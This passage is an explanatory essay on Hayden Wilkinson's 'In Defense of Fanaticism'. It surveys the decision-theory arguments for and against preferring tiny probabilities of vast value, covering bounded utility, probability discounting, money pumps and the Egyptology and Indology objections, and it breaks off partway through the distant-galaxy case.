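# Hayden Wilkinson's "In Defense of Fanaticism" and its critics

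## What does Wilkinson defend, and why do most people resist it?

Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* is a paper in moral philosophy and decision theory, the study of how to choose when you don't know how things will turn out. The Global Priorities Institute, a research centre in Oxford, released it as a working paper in September 2020, and the journal *Ethics* published it in January 2022. Wilkinson argues that a tiny probability of a vast enough good is better than a modest good for certain, however tiny the probability. He calls this claim Fanaticism and admits that its implications go against his own intuition. He defends it by arguing that every way of denying it commits you to something harder to believe.

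The paper opens with a choice that Wilkinson calls Dyson's Wager. You have $2,000 to give away. One charity hands out bednets against malaria and will certainly prevent one more death with your money. The other funds speculative research into computing with positronium, a kind of matter that will be everywhere in the very distant future. The physicist Freeman Dyson worked out that, in a universe with the right structure, a computation could run forever on a finite supply of energy if it hibernated from time to time. Simulated minds could then live blissful lives without end. Our universe probably lacks that structure, but nobody can rule it out. So there is a tiny probability that your donation, and only yours, will lead to infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson suggests 1 in 10^100 as an example, where 10^100 is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

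Should you buy the bednets? Most people think so.

### Expected value, expected utility and totalism

Decision theorists describe an option as a lottery, meaning its possible outcomes and their probabilities. Suppose one option saves one life for certain, while another has a one-in-five chance of saving ten lives and otherwise saves nobody. Expected value theory ranks lotteries by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. The safe option scores 1 and the gamble scores 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the theory ranks the gamble higher.

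Expected utility theory is the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022). It adds a step. Before weighting by probability, you convert value into utility, using some function that rises as value rises. If utility is the square root of value, the safe option still scores 1, but the gamble now scores about 0.63 and loses. It wins again once the prize passes 25 lives. Other functions have an upper limit. If the utility of saving *n* lives is *n*/(*n* + 1), for example, it never reaches 1. The safe option then scores 0.5 and the gamble always scores less than 0.2, so the safe option is better no matter how many lives the gamble could save.

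Both theories need an account of what makes outcomes valuable. Wilkinson assumes totalism, the view that an outcome's value is the sum of the value of all the lives it contains. An extra life of a given quality adds the same amount no matter how many people already exist, so value has no upper limit. Together, totalism and expected value theory imply that the positronium research is better than the bednets at any probability of success above zero.

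The problem in Dyson's Wager also arises when the stakes are finite. *Tiny probabilities of great value*, an online guest essay, describes a charity with a 10^-26 chance of saving 10^27 lives. Its expected value is ten lives, which is more than one life saved for certain. The problem also arises without totalism. If you care about the average value of lives rather than their total, one blissful life can raise the average as far as you like, provided it lasts long enough.

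### What the thesis claims

Wilkinson defines Fanaticism for finite goods only. It is the claim that, for any probability *ε* above zero and any finite value *v*, there is some finite value *V* such that getting *V* with probability *ε*, and 0 otherwise, is better than getting *v* for certain.

The fanatic names a prize only after you name the probability and the sure good, and the definition doesn't fix how large that prize must be. At a one-in-a-million chance, an expected value theorist wants more than a million lives before giving up one sure life. Someone who takes the square root of value as utility wants more than a trillion. Both are fanatics, though they disagree about how large the prize must be and about many ordinary gambles, including the one with ten lives above. Fanaticism is therefore weaker than expected value theory, because it follows from the theory but you can hold it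 while rejecting the theory. Wilkinson adds in passing that it is also weaker than expected utility theory, but that is true only of versions without a ceiling on utility.

The thesis is also stronger than it looks because the 0 in the definition can represent a world with billions of happy people, not just an empty one. Totalism, as Wilkinson uses it, fixes the ratios between differences in value but not the zero point, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit put zero at different temperatures. Fanaticism therefore covers gambles even when every outcome contains enormous amounts of happiness, or of suffering, as long as the differences in value between outcomes have the right proportions.

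To deny the thesis, you need only one probability and one sure good such that no finite prize at that probability is better than the sure good. You can deny it without holding that reason always forbids such long shots. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) distinguishes the view that rationality requires fanatical preferences from the view that it requires the opposite ones, and points out that it might require neither.

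Philosophers have used "fanaticism" in different senses. Nick Bostrom, in *Infinite Ethics* (2011), described a "fanaticism problem" for a rule that puts the chance of infinite good ahead of everything finite. Under that rule, an act that raised the chance by 0.00000000000001 per cent would be right even if it was certain to destroy a million human species. Beckstead (2013), in a doctoral thesis, reserved "fanaticism" for accepting any chance of an infinite good, however small. The thesis used "recklessness" for accepting any odds, however long, if the finite prize is large enough, and "timidity" for the opposite. Wilkinson's Fanaticism is close to Beckstead's recklessness, and Beckstead and Thomas kept the term "recklessness" in their later joint paper, so the two literatures use different names for much the same idea.

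The best-known finite case is Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a short dialogue that takes its name from Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog post *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A mugger who has forgotten his gun offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in return for a wallet worth one happy day. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will deliver at 1 in 10 quadrillion, calculates an expected gain of 99 days, and hands over the wallet.

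### From finite prizes to infinite ones

If Fanaticism covers only finite goods, Wilkinson needs another principle to connect it to Dyson's Wager. He uses Stochastic Dominance, which he also relies on heavily later in the paper. Under this principle, one lottery is at least as good as another if, for every level of value, it has at least as high a probability of reaching that level. It is strictly better if its probability is also higher for some level.

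Wilkinson illustrates this with two lotteries. The first gives value 1 with probability 1/2 and otherwise 0. The second gives value 2 with probability 1/3, value 1 with probability 1/3, and otherwise 0. The second has a higher chance of giving at least 1 (2/3 rather than 1/2) and a higher chance of giving at least 2 (1/3 rather than zero), so it is better whatever your attitude to risk. The principle doesn't rank saving one life for certain against a one-in-five chance of saving ten, because the safe option is likelier to save at least one life and the gamble is likelier to save ten. A cautious person can therefore accept the principle and still choose the safe option.

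Fanaticism implies that some finite number of blissful lives at probability *ε* is better than one life for certain. Stochastic Dominance implies that infinitely many blissful lives at the same probability are better still, so the research is better than the bednets. The inference doesn't work in reverse, since you could rank infinite goods above all finite ones and still deny Fanaticism about the finite ones.

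Stochastic Dominance is hard to reject, but it isn't quite neutral between Fanaticism and the alternatives. A popular way of avoiding Fanaticism is to round tiny probabilities down to zero, and in its plainest form this rule violates the principle, because it counts adding a minute chance of something better to a sure good as no improvement. Wilkinson wrote in his January 2021 draft, *In defence of fanaticism*, that he knew of no serious proposal in decision theory that violated Stochastic Dominance, but he dropped the remark from the same passage in *Ethics*.

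### The objection from intuition

Wilkinson suspects that the most persuasive objection to Fanaticism is the simplest, that it is too counterintuitive to be true. Tarsney uses two choices to illustrate how strong this reaction can be. In the first, you can have a hundred years of good life for certain, or take a gamble with a one-in-10^100 chance of an even better life and instant death otherwise. In the second, the future of all sentient life on Earth is at stake. Tarsney expects most people to keep the sure thing in both cases, however great the prize.

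Wilkinson replies that people handle small probabilities badly, so these intuitions deserve little weight. He cites Garrett, Mitchell and Scurich (2018), who found jurors as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in 1,000,000. Gurmankin and Baron (2005) found that many respondents thought an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. In an experiment by McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of catastrophic loss.

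These findings give some reason to distrust the intuition against fanaticism, though less than Wilkinson needs. They show people treating 1 per cent as if it were zero, which looks foolish on reflection. But in Tarsney's cases, you can remind yourself that 1 in 10^100 isn't zero and still want the hundred years. Dismissing such intuitions as unreliable also threatens Wilkinson's own premises, because some of his positive arguments ask readers to trust their judgement about minute differences in probability and unimaginably large prizes.

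Beckstead gives a better reason to doubt the intuition, which is that people can't really comprehend goods that grow without limit. Someone who tries to imagine the prize probably imagines something far too small, like a trillion lives. Even under expected value theory, it is correct to save one life for certain rather than take a 1 in 10^100 chance of saving a trillion. So the intuition may be a sound response to the wrong case, which is a reason to hold it less firmly but hardly a reason to drop it. Wilkinson asks only that readers consider the arguments on the other side, and that request is justified.

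### The objection from tolerance

Nicholas Smith argues in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014) that any reasonable norm for decisions must tolerate small errors, because nobody has the time or computing power to assign perfectly precise probabilities. Every plausible theory lets you ignore outcomes with probability 0. If the theory allows a margin of error around 0, you may also ignore outcomes whose probability is below some small threshold.

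This threatens Fanaticism only if the threshold is the same for every lottery, as the eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon held. Smith seems to prefer a threshold that varies between lotteries. In a lottery with finitely many outcomes, the threshold can then be lower than the probability of the least likely outcome, in which case you never ignore the fanatic's long shot.

Wilkinson argues against the fixed threshold by applying tolerance to the threshold itself. Suppose a norm lets you ignore anything less likely than one in a million. That norm must also tolerate small errors, so you may ignore anything less likely than two in a million. After a million such steps, you may ignore every outcome. He applies the same argument to a norm for accepting risks. If a one-in-ten chance of some prize beats a small sure gain, tolerance lets you take the gamble at slightly worse odds, then slightly worse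 again, until you may take long shots that even expected value theory would forbid.

Smith could probably stop the regress by treating the margin as part of the original norm and applying it only once. Similarly, a police officer who lets drivers exceed the speed limit by two miles an hour hasn't set a new limit that they can also exceed by two.

Even so, the objection fails because it relies entirely on imprecision, and some tiny probabilities are precise. The chance that 332 fair coin tosses all land heads is exactly 1 in 2^332, or about 1 in 10^100. Being allowed to round off probabilities we can't measure doesn't justify rounding off this one. And the fact that someone short of time may round is weak evidence about which option is really better.

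### The objection from mortality

People often defend expected value theory by appeal to the long run. If you take the same gamble many times, with independent draws, your average winnings will almost certainly approach its expected value. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Bradley Monton (2019) replies that we live only once, and not for very long. He argues that in some situations, people who maximise expected utility will very likely end up needlessly poor, and that we should treat very small probabilities as zero.

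The forum post *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* considers a bet that pays off with probability 10^-21. If you took it once a second for sixty years, you would make about 1.9 billion bets, and the chance of never winning would be 0.999999999998.

Wilkinson grants that this has force when you are choosing for your own sake. But in morality, he says, what matters is how the whole world goes, and that depends on the decisions of countless agents. If they all maximise expected value, some of their long shots will eventually succeed.

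This is the weakest of his replies. If all eight billion people on Earth bet once a second for sixty years, each time with a 10^-21 chance of winning, the chance of even one win would be only about 1.5 per cent. If each bet had a 1 in 10^100 chance, it would be negligible. Fanaticism covers every probability above zero, so for any finite number of agents, some probability is low enough that they will almost certainly all lose. Wilkinson suggests in a footnote that the world plausibly contains infinitely many decision-makers. That would solve the problem if their bets were independent, but in Dyson's Wager they aren't, because every donor to positronium research loses if the universe has the wrong structure.

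Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, makes a related argument that doesn't depend on there being many people. He argues that, across a long series of their own choices, all but the most risk-averse agents would prefer a policy of always maximising expected value. This is plausible for everyday risks, but much less persuasive when the odds are so long that the whole series will almost certainly contain no win.

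Wilkinson concedes that he hasn't refuted Monton, though it isn't clear how much there is to refute. Monton is right that the fanatic will almost certainly end up worse off, but a fanatic who understands the probabilities already knows this. They disagree about whether near-certain failure makes an option worse when the prize is large enough. The shortness of life doesn't settle that question, so the objection from mortality ultimately reduces to the objection from intuition.

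### Four arguments without expected value theory

Fanatical verdicts have had few defenders. Wilkinson names Blaise Pascal, Derek Parfit and Alan Hájek, and observes that even they mostly accepted such verdicts because expected value theory implies them. That reason won't persuade anyone who rejects the theory, and people often reject it because of these verdicts. So Wilkinson gives four arguments that don't assume expected value theory. They assume totalism, Stochastic Dominance and transitivity (if one lottery is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third), but not that every pair of lotteries can be ranked.

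Wilkinson takes his first argument from Beckstead. A slightly lower chance of success seems worth accepting for a vastly larger prize, and enough trades of this kind lead from a sure good to a minute chance of an enormous one. His second argument is a dilemma for people who deny Fanaticism. They must either let the ranking of two lotteries change when all the values in them are multiplied by the same number, or let it depend on arbitrarily small differences in probability. The last two arguments, which he calls the Egyptology and Indology Objections, concern uncertainty about distant events that your choice can't affect.

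Riley Harris's *Summary* of the paper for the Global Priorities Institute presents the case as three decisions that anyone building a non-fanatical theory has to make, each with at least one unwelcome result. Wilkinson considers each of his four arguments more compelling than the one before, and he doesn't rely heavily on the first. He says a reader could refuse one of the trades and consider that only a minor drawback.

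## What does it cost to discount small probabilities, bound utility or be averse to risk?

### The continuum argument

Wilkinson compares saving one stranger's life for certain with a 0.999999 chance of saving 10^10 lives, which seems clearly better. A 0.999999² chance of saving 10^(10^10) lives seems better again, and you can keep making such trades as long as the prize grows fast enough. After about 700,000 trades, your chance of saving anyone is below one half. After a little over 230 million, it is below 1 in 10^100. If every trade is an improvement and betterness is transitive, the final lottery is better than saving one life for certain. The same reasoning works for any sure good and any probability above zero, so Fanaticism follows.

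Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a devil who offers you trades on your deathbed. You start with a ticket for one more year of happy life. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance that the ticket works by 0.1 per cent. After 50,000 trades, you hold a ticket for 10^50,000 years that works with a probability of less than 1 in 10^21, and you die that night.

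Besides transitivity, the argument requires a premise that Wilkinson calls Minimal Trade-Offs. On this premise, there is some ratio *r* below 1 such that, for any prize and any chance of getting it, a large enough prize at *r* times that chance is better. (The statement printed in *Ethics* reverses the two lotteries.) The ratio has to be the same at every step. Otherwise your chance of success might fall from 1 to 0.75, then to 0.625, and so on, approaching one half but never reaching it.

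Anyone who rejects Fanaticism and keeps transitivity must therefore refuse a trade somewhere. Beckstead and Thomas argue that this is harder than it looks. Suppose a raffle gives you a 0.1 chance of saving 1,000 lives, and you refuse to swap it for a 0.099 chance of saving any number, however large. Now suppose the raffle is changed so that, if you win, you save 10,000 lives 99 per cent of the time and 999 lives otherwise. That is surely an improvement, since you risk one life for a very likely gain of 9,000. Each further change multiplies the main prize by ten and takes one more life from the consolation prize. After a thousand changes, you have a 0.099 chance of saving 10^1003 lives and otherwise save nobody, which is the kind of lottery you refused. So you must also reject at least one of these changes, and it is difficult to see which.

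### The scale dilemma

Wilkinson's second argument relies on Scale Independence, the principle that multiplying all the values in two lotteries by the same positive number doesn't change their ranking. He gives two reasons to accept it. The first is the totalist view that every extra life counts the same. The second is that totalism doesn't supply a unit of value, so the same outcome can be worth 1 on one scale and 3 on another, and he thinks it absurd for a theory of risk to treat the outcome differently depending on the scale. This second reason is weaker than he suggests, because changing the scale isn't the same as tripling the number of lives saved. A theory that treats large stakes differently needs a unit for measuring them, but a person who counts lives already has an obvious one.

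Suppose you deny Fanaticism because you think that no prize at a one-in-a-million chance is better than saving 100 lives for certain. You might still think that a one-in-a-million chance of saving 10^12 lives is better than saving one life for certain. If you multiply both numbers of lives by 100, the choice is between a one-in-a-million chance of saving 10^14 lives and saving 100 lives for certain, and you have already said that the long shot isn't better. So your ranking changes with the scale.

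You can keep Scale Independence by saying that no prize at one in a million is better than any sure good, however trivial. But then any list of probabilities from one in a million to 1, however closely spaced, must contain two neighbours such that no prize at the lower probability is better than any prize at the higher one. Otherwise you could scale up the trades between neighbours and join them into a chain from the trivial sure good to a better prize at one in a million. Wilkinson illustrates the result with four lotteries, where *p* is the lower of the two probabilities.

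| Lottery | Value of the prize | Probability of winning it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L0 | 0 | 1 |
| L1 | 10^(10^10) | *p* |
| L2 | almost 0 | very slightly more than *p* |
| L3 | 10^(10^10) | very slightly more than *p* |

L1 and L2 are both better than L0 and worse than L3, but L1 is no better than L2. So if you start with L3, losing almost the entire prize is no worse than losing a tiny amount of probability. Nobody can measure probabilities precisely enough to apply a ranking like this.

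You might object that fanatics are just as sensitive to the difference between a probability of zero and a tiny one. Wilkinson replies that the impossible and the possible differ in kind. His better reply, in a footnote, is that for any particular prize the fanatic can usually ignore sufficiently low probabilities, and so never needs unlimited precision.

### Bounded utility

Expected utility theory avoids Fanaticism if utility has a ceiling, as in the earlier example of *n*/(*n* + 1). Another such function is 1 − e^(−*x*), where *x* is the number of lives you save. In Wilkinson's sequence, someone with this utility function accepts the first trade and refuses the second, because the utility of saving 10^10 lives is so close to the ceiling that no larger prize can make up for the lower chance of winning.

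Bounded utility violates Scale Independence. With the same function, a 0.9 chance of saving two lives scores 0.778, higher than the 0.632 for saving one life for certain. Tripling all the values reverses the ranking. Saving three lives for certain scores 0.950, while a 0.9 chance of saving six scores 0.898.

Wilkinson objects that each life matters as much as the last, but someone with bounded utility can agree. Utility in this theory describes how you handle risk, so you can value every life equally and still be less willing to gamble when more lives are at stake. Aversion to risk alone doesn't explain the reversal, since someone who takes the square root of value as utility is averse to risk at every scale but never reverses a ranking in this way. The reversal comes from caution that grows with the stakes, and every bounded utility function requires some of this caution. That doesn't seem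 incoherent, so Scale Independence alone can't refute bounded utility.

There is also a good case for a ceiling on utility. Kosonen (2025), in *Expected Value Fanaticism*, notes that the standard axioms of expected utility theory typically require one, so people who accept the theory because of its axioms can hardly call it ad hoc. Tarsney quotes the mathematician Robert Aumann, who objected to unbounded utility in 1977 with a choice much like Tarsney's example about a hundred years of good life.

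The more serious problem with bounding utility arises at ordinary probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a coin toss that gives you 10^10 years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. A second toss gives you 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If the value of 10^10 happy years is close enough to the ceiling on utility, the theory ranks the first toss higher, because the extra second of misery outweighs all the extra happy years. Raising the ceiling avoids this verdict, but the same problem returns with bigger numbers. Kosonen also points out that with a high enough ceiling, the theory again favours long shots that look fanatical.

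A ceiling on utility can even favour long shots. In another of Beckstead and Thomas's cases, the historians of a utopia are almost sure that its past was as good as its present. You can either benefit everyone alive if the historians are right, or benefit a few people if an unlikely conspiracy theory about a horrible past is true. If the historians are right, the world's utility is already near the ceiling and benefiting everyone adds almost nothing, so the second option may be better.

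A floor on utility is even harder to accept. Near the floor, you would have to accept an enormous increase in possible suffering in exchange for a tiny increase in the chance of avoiding it. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that additional years of misery ever become less bad, and they are surely right.

### Probability discounting

Smith and Monton instead leave value unbounded and ignore very improbable outcomes. Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022) collects some proposed thresholds. Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, his figure for the chance that a 56-year-old man dies within a day, and Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768. Monton's threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, but he thinks everyone may choose their own. As Kosonen says, letting people choose is more reasonable for personal preferences than for ethics, where the question is which option is better.

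The simplest rule is to ignore every outcome whose probability is below the threshold, scale up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and maximise expected value. Suppose the threshold is one in a million, and a lottery has ten million equally likely tickets, each of which saves a different number of lives, from a thousand upwards. Every outcome has a probability of one in ten million, so you ignore them all and have nothing left to evaluate, even though the lottery is certain to save at least a thousand people.

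The rule's conflict with Stochastic Dominance is also hard to remove. Kosonen shows that using the ignored outcomes to break ties isn't enough. Suppose the threshold is 0.03. One lottery gives you $10 with probability 0.5 and $100 with probability 0.01. Another gives you $10 with probability 0.49 and $100 with probability 0.02. The second is better, since it replaces a 1 per cent chance of $10 with a 1 per cent chance of $100. But once you ignore the $100 prizes and scale up the other probabilities, the first lottery is worth $5.05 and the second $5.00. Because these values aren't tied, the tie-breaker doesn't apply, and the rule ranks the worse lottery higher.

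Beckstead and Thomas describe a more defensible version, called tail discounting. You rank the possible outcomes from worst to best, set aside a small slice of probability at each end, and compare the expected values of what remains. You use the two ends only to break ties. In the lottery with ten million tickets, you set aside roughly the ten best and the ten worst. Kosonen's two lotteries with dollar prizes tie because they differ only in their best 2 per cent, and the tie-break favours the better one.

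Tail discounting has the advantage over bounded utility that it agrees with expected value theory about most gambles at middling probabilities. It therefore gives the sensible answer about the coin tosses. It also respects Scale Independence, because the threshold doesn't depend on the size of the prize. But it is sensitive to tiny differences in probability, as Wilkinson's four lotteries show. With a threshold of one in a million, you make about 13.8 million of his trades and then refuse the next one, whatever the prize. Beckstead and Thomas add that the threshold doesn't exclude long shots just above it. If the threshold is 1 in 100,000, a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a large enough prize is still better than the certainty of any finite good, which most people who find fanaticism absurd will also find absurd.

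### Money pumps

Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) explains how philosophers test a supposed requirement of rationality. They look for a situation in which an otherwise rational person who violates it pays for something they could have kept for free, despite knowing in advance what choices they would face.

Probability discounters violate the axiom of Independence, which says that if one lottery is better than another, then a given chance of the first is better than the same chance of the second, as long as you get the same thing otherwise. Suppose a discounter ignores probabilities below one in a million. She prefers a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving 10^20 lives to saving one life for certain. But suppose she gets her chosen option only if she first wins a draw with a 1 per cent chance. Her chance of saving 10^20 lives is now 1 in 10 million, which she ignores, so she prefers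 the 1 per cent chance of saving one life.

This makes her exploitable. Suppose she holds a ticket that saves one life if she wins the draw, and after winning she may swap it for the long shot. She knows she would swap. Before the draw, she would prefer not to swap after winning, so she pays a dollar to have the option removed. But she could have kept her ticket for free by declining the swap.

Smith and Monton answered an earlier objection about sequences of choices by saying that people should evaluate related choices together. Kosonen argues that this reply can't be used against the money pump for Independence. The discounter could resolve in advance never to swap, but after winning the draw she would have to act against her own ranking to keep that resolution.

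Fanatics can be money-pumped too, using the St Petersburg game. In this game, you toss a coin until it lands heads and the prize doubles with each toss, so the expected prize is infinite. In Kosonen's version of the pump, a fanatic starts with a ticket for a slightly improved game. She thinks the ordinary game is better than any finite prize, so once she learns what her ticket has won, she will pay $100 to swap it for a new ordinary game. She foresees this, so she pays $50 beforehand to rule out the swap, although she could have kept the ticket for free.

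The money pump against the discounter is more worrying than the one against the fanatic, because it works in a simple case with three possible outcomes, whereas the fanatic loses money only in a game with infinitely many possible prizes. Someone who maximises bounded expected utility avoids both, which is perhaps the strongest point in favour of bounding utility.

### Risk-weighted expected utility

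Ordinary risk aversion doesn't rule out Fanaticism in Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory. The theory starts with the utility of the worst outcome, then adds each possible improvement in utility, weighted by a function *r* of the probability of doing at least that well. A lottery that gives a prize with probability *p* and otherwise 0 therefore has a value of *r*(*p*) times the utility of the prize.

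If utility equals value and the risk function *r*(*p*) is *p*², a one-in-five chance of saving ten lives has a value of only 0.04 × 10 = 0.4, so you prefer to save one life for certain. For a one-in-a-million chance, *r* is 10^−12, so you prefer the gamble only if it could save more than a trillion lives. As long as utility is unbounded, a large enough prize will still make you prefer the gamble under any risk function that is above zero for every probability above zero.

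The theory is attractive because it separates how much you value an outcome from how much you dislike risk. It lets you count every life equally, respect Scale Independence and still be cautious, but it doesn't prevent the sequence of trades.

Unless utility has a ceiling, a risk function avoids Fanaticism only if it is zero for some probabilities above zero. Beckstead and Thomas note that Buchak's formal theory rules this out by requiring the function to always increase, though she relaxes the requirement in some of her discussion. With such a function, you ignore improbable good outcomes, and tail discounting is essentially an extreme version of the same idea. Making the function continuous doesn't help much, because a large enough prize is still better than any sure good if its probability is just above the point where the function leaves zero, while no prize counts at all if its probability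 is just below that point.

### Incomplete preferences and rescue cases

In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney argues that nobody can follow the intuition against fanaticism both fully and consistently. In real life, long shots usually change a probability that is already substantial, as when your vote slightly raises a candidate's chance of winning. A thorough anti-fanatic should therefore prefer some sure improvement to any small enough shift in probability, however much better one outcome is than the other. Suppose a shift of one in a million is small enough. Imagine a million equally likely states of the world, each containing 1,000,001 units of some good. Add one unit to every state, but take 1,000,001 units away from one of them. The anti-fanatic approves, because a sure gain outweighs a one-in-a-million chance of a great loss. Do this once for each state, and every state ends up with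 1,000,000 units, which is certainly worse than what you started with. So the anti-fanatic's preferences form a cycle. People with bounded utility or tail discounting avoid the cycle only because they sometimes accept such fanatical trades. Tarsney concludes that opponents of fanaticism should leave some pairs of lotteries unranked. This doesn't escape Wilkinson's arguments, which never assume that you can rank every pair, but it makes the results easier to accept, because it is less strange for L1 and L2 to be incomparable than for L2 to be better.

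Kowalczyk, in *Saving Fanaticism*, defends a fanaticism limited to rescue cases. A volcano threatens two islands, one with a single inhabitant and the other with four. Your boat will certainly reach the small island but has only a one-in-three chance of reaching the large one. Suppose the five people are equally likely to be arranged in any way across the islands. Heading for the small island then gives each person a 3/15 chance of survival, and heading for the large one gives each a 4/15 chance. The large island is better for everyone, and learning who is on which island shouldn't change your choice, because it doesn't matter whom you save. The argument works whenever you save more people in expectation, so at any probability above zero, a large enough population makes the long shot better. Even people who discount small probabilities in their own lives should welcome this, since each person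 gets a better chance of survival, not a lower chance of some larger good. With the bounded utility function used above, the small island scores 0.632 and the large one 0.327, so you would choose the option that gives everyone a lower chance of survival. However, Kowalczyk's premises contradict each other when infinitely many people might exist. He suggests that it is indeterminate which premise fails in such cases, and that fanaticism about rescues is true either way. He only sketches this solution, and until someone works it out, the contradiction remains a reason to doubt the premises.

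## Does rejecting fanaticism make today's choices depend on ancient Egypt?

Wilkinson's last two arguments extend an old objection to averageism, the view that an outcome is as good as the average quality of all the lives in it. Suppose you are deciding whether to have a child whose life would have quality 5. If everyone else who ever lives averages 4, averageism implies that having the child makes the world better, because it raises the average. But suppose archaeologists discover that the ancient Egyptians lived so well that the average is 6. Then having the child lowers the average and makes the world worse, although nothing about the child or anyone alive today has changed. This is known as the Egyptology Objection. Jefferson McMahan made it in 1981, though philosophers often credit it to Derek Parfit.

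Totalists avoid the objection, because the child adds 5 to the total whatever happened in Egypt. But Wilkinson argues that totalists who deny Fanaticism face the same objection when they choose between lotteries.

### When you know what happened

The severe version of Wilkinson's argument applies to theories that violate Background Independence, the principle that adding the same fixed value to every outcome of two lotteries doesn't change their ranking. For a totalist, an outcome includes everything that ever happens, so a happier ancient Egypt would add a fixed value to every outcome you could bring about today. If your theory violates the principle, that addition can reverse how it ranks your options.

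Suppose we use the utility function *n*/(*n* + 1) again, but with *n* as the number of happy lives in all of history. If history is otherwise empty, one happy life for certain scores 0.5 and a one-half chance of ten happy lives scores about 0.455. Adding nine happy ancient Egyptians reverses the ranking, because the sure thing then scores about 0.909 and the gamble scores 0.925. You could avoid the reversal by applying the function only to the lives you affect. But then you would need a baseline for measuring your effects, and your ranking would no longer depend only on how good the outcomes are.

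Wilkinson gives expected utility theory with a concave or bounded utility function as an example of a theory that violates Background Independence, but some such functions satisfy it. The utility function −e^(−*x*), where *x* is the total value of the outcome, never rises above 0. Adding *b* to every outcome multiplies every utility by e^(−*b*), so the ranking stays the same. Someone with this function also denies Fanaticism. They prefer a sure gain of 1, with a utility of about −0.37, to a 1 in 100 chance of any prize, however large, because the expected utility of that gamble is below −0.99.

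The drawback of this function is unlimited aversion to losses. You would rather lose six lives for certain, which scores −403, than accept a one-in-a-million chance of losing twenty, which scores −486. Russell (2023), in *On two arguments for fanaticism*, calls this kind of view Negative Fanaticism. It holds that for any loss and any probability above zero, some larger loss at that probability is worse than the first loss for certain.

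Choosing a different function won't help, because Background Independence requires the same caution at every level of value. If you prefer a sure 1 to an even chance of 0 or 2, you must also prefer a sure −1,000 to an even chance of −1,001 or −999. A function that keeps curving in this way must fall without limit as value decreases. Russell proves a more general result using the Sure Thing Principle. Under that principle, if two options are equally good unless some event happens, you should rank them as you would if you knew it had happened. Together with Background Independence and a few structural assumptions, the principle implies Fanaticism, Negative Fanaticism or both.

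### When you don't know what happened

Suppose you keep Background Independence but deny Fanaticism. You think a 1 in 100 chance of a prize, however large, is never better than 1 unit of value for certain, so you don't prefer a 1 in 100 chance of 10,000 units to the certain unit. You are also unsure how much value ancient Egypt contained, and your uncertainty follows a Cauchy distribution (bell-shaped, with very heavy tails) with a median of 0 and a scale of 100. Half the probability lies between −100 and 100, but there is still about a 1 in 16,000 chance that the value is more than a million units from zero.

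A totalist cares about total value, so you have to compare the options with Egypt included.

| Total value | Chance that the sure good reaches it | Chance that the gamble reaches it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1,000 | 0.9683 | 0.9686 |
| −50 | 0.6501 | 0.6511 |
| 0 | 0.5032 | 0.5050 |
| 100 | 0.2516 | 0.2575 |

The gamble is likelier to reach every other total too, so Stochastic Dominance makes it better. (Wilkinson names the safe option at this step in *Ethics*, which is a slip.)

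To see why, consider the chance of reaching a total of at least 0. The sure unit makes the difference only if Egypt's value is between −1 and 0, which has a probability of 0.0032. The gamble makes the difference if you win and Egypt's value is between −10,000 and 0, which has a probability of 0.0050. The heavy tails keep the gamble ahead at very low totals. If your uncertainty followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100, the sure good would be more likely to reach at least −100 (0.8438 versus 0.8429), and neither option would dominate.

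So your uncertainty about Egypt makes you prefer a gamble that you wouldn't prefer if you knew what had happened there. Wilkinson concedes that this is less devastating than the severe version, because you may know enough about Egypt to rule out such a distribution. You certainly do for very long shots, because the distribution's scale has to be roughly as large as the sure good divided by the probability of winning. If the sure good is one life and the chance of winning is 1 in 10^100, you would need to think it about as likely as not that Egypt's value was more than 10^100 lives away from zero. The example still counts against theories that deny Fanaticism, since a theory of what is better should handle strange beliefs as well as sensible ones. Egypt also stands in for everything you can't affect, and Tarsney argues that your uncertainty about all of that is large enough to matter for many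 less extreme gambles.

### The Indology Objection

Wilkinson next replaces Egypt with the Indus Valley Civilization, which lasted from 3300 to 1300 BCE and which archaeologists understand less well. Suppose your uncertainty about how much value this civilization contained makes the gamble better, but years of research would reveal the exact amount. Whatever the amount, it would add the same value to every outcome of both options, so by Background Independence you would then conclude that the gamble is no better than the sure good. You know this before doing the research, yet under Stochastic Dominance you can't draw that conclusion until the research is done. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than Fanaticism.

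Russell thinks the objection depends on Negative Reflection, the principle that one option is not better than another now if, for some question, it would not be better after you learned the answer, whatever that answer was.

Not every theory that denies Fanaticism violates this principle. If utility has both a ceiling and a floor, an option's expected utility is an average over the possible findings, so a gamble can't be better now unless some finding would make it better. Such a theory avoids the Indology Objection, but if it applies a single utility function to total value, it faces the severe version of the Egyptology Objection. Tail discounting, by contrast, respects Background Independence, so the Indology Objection applies to it in full. The Indology Objection also applies to the utility function −e^(−*x*), because the Cauchy distribution's lower tail gives both options an expected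 utility of minus infinity, so only Stochastic Dominance can rank them.

### Beckstead and Thomas's distant galaxy

Beckstead and Thomas use the same idea about irrelevant events to argue for Fanaticism, but their argument doesn't require heavy tails. Suppose you can choose between a 0.98 chance of creating a million happy lives and a 0.01 chance of creating 100. The first is obviously better. Now suppose a distant galaxy contains 100 happy lives exactly when the first option would succeed.

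| | Probability 0.98 | Probability 0.01 | Probability 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First option | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Second option | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Distant galaxy | 100 | 0 | 0 |
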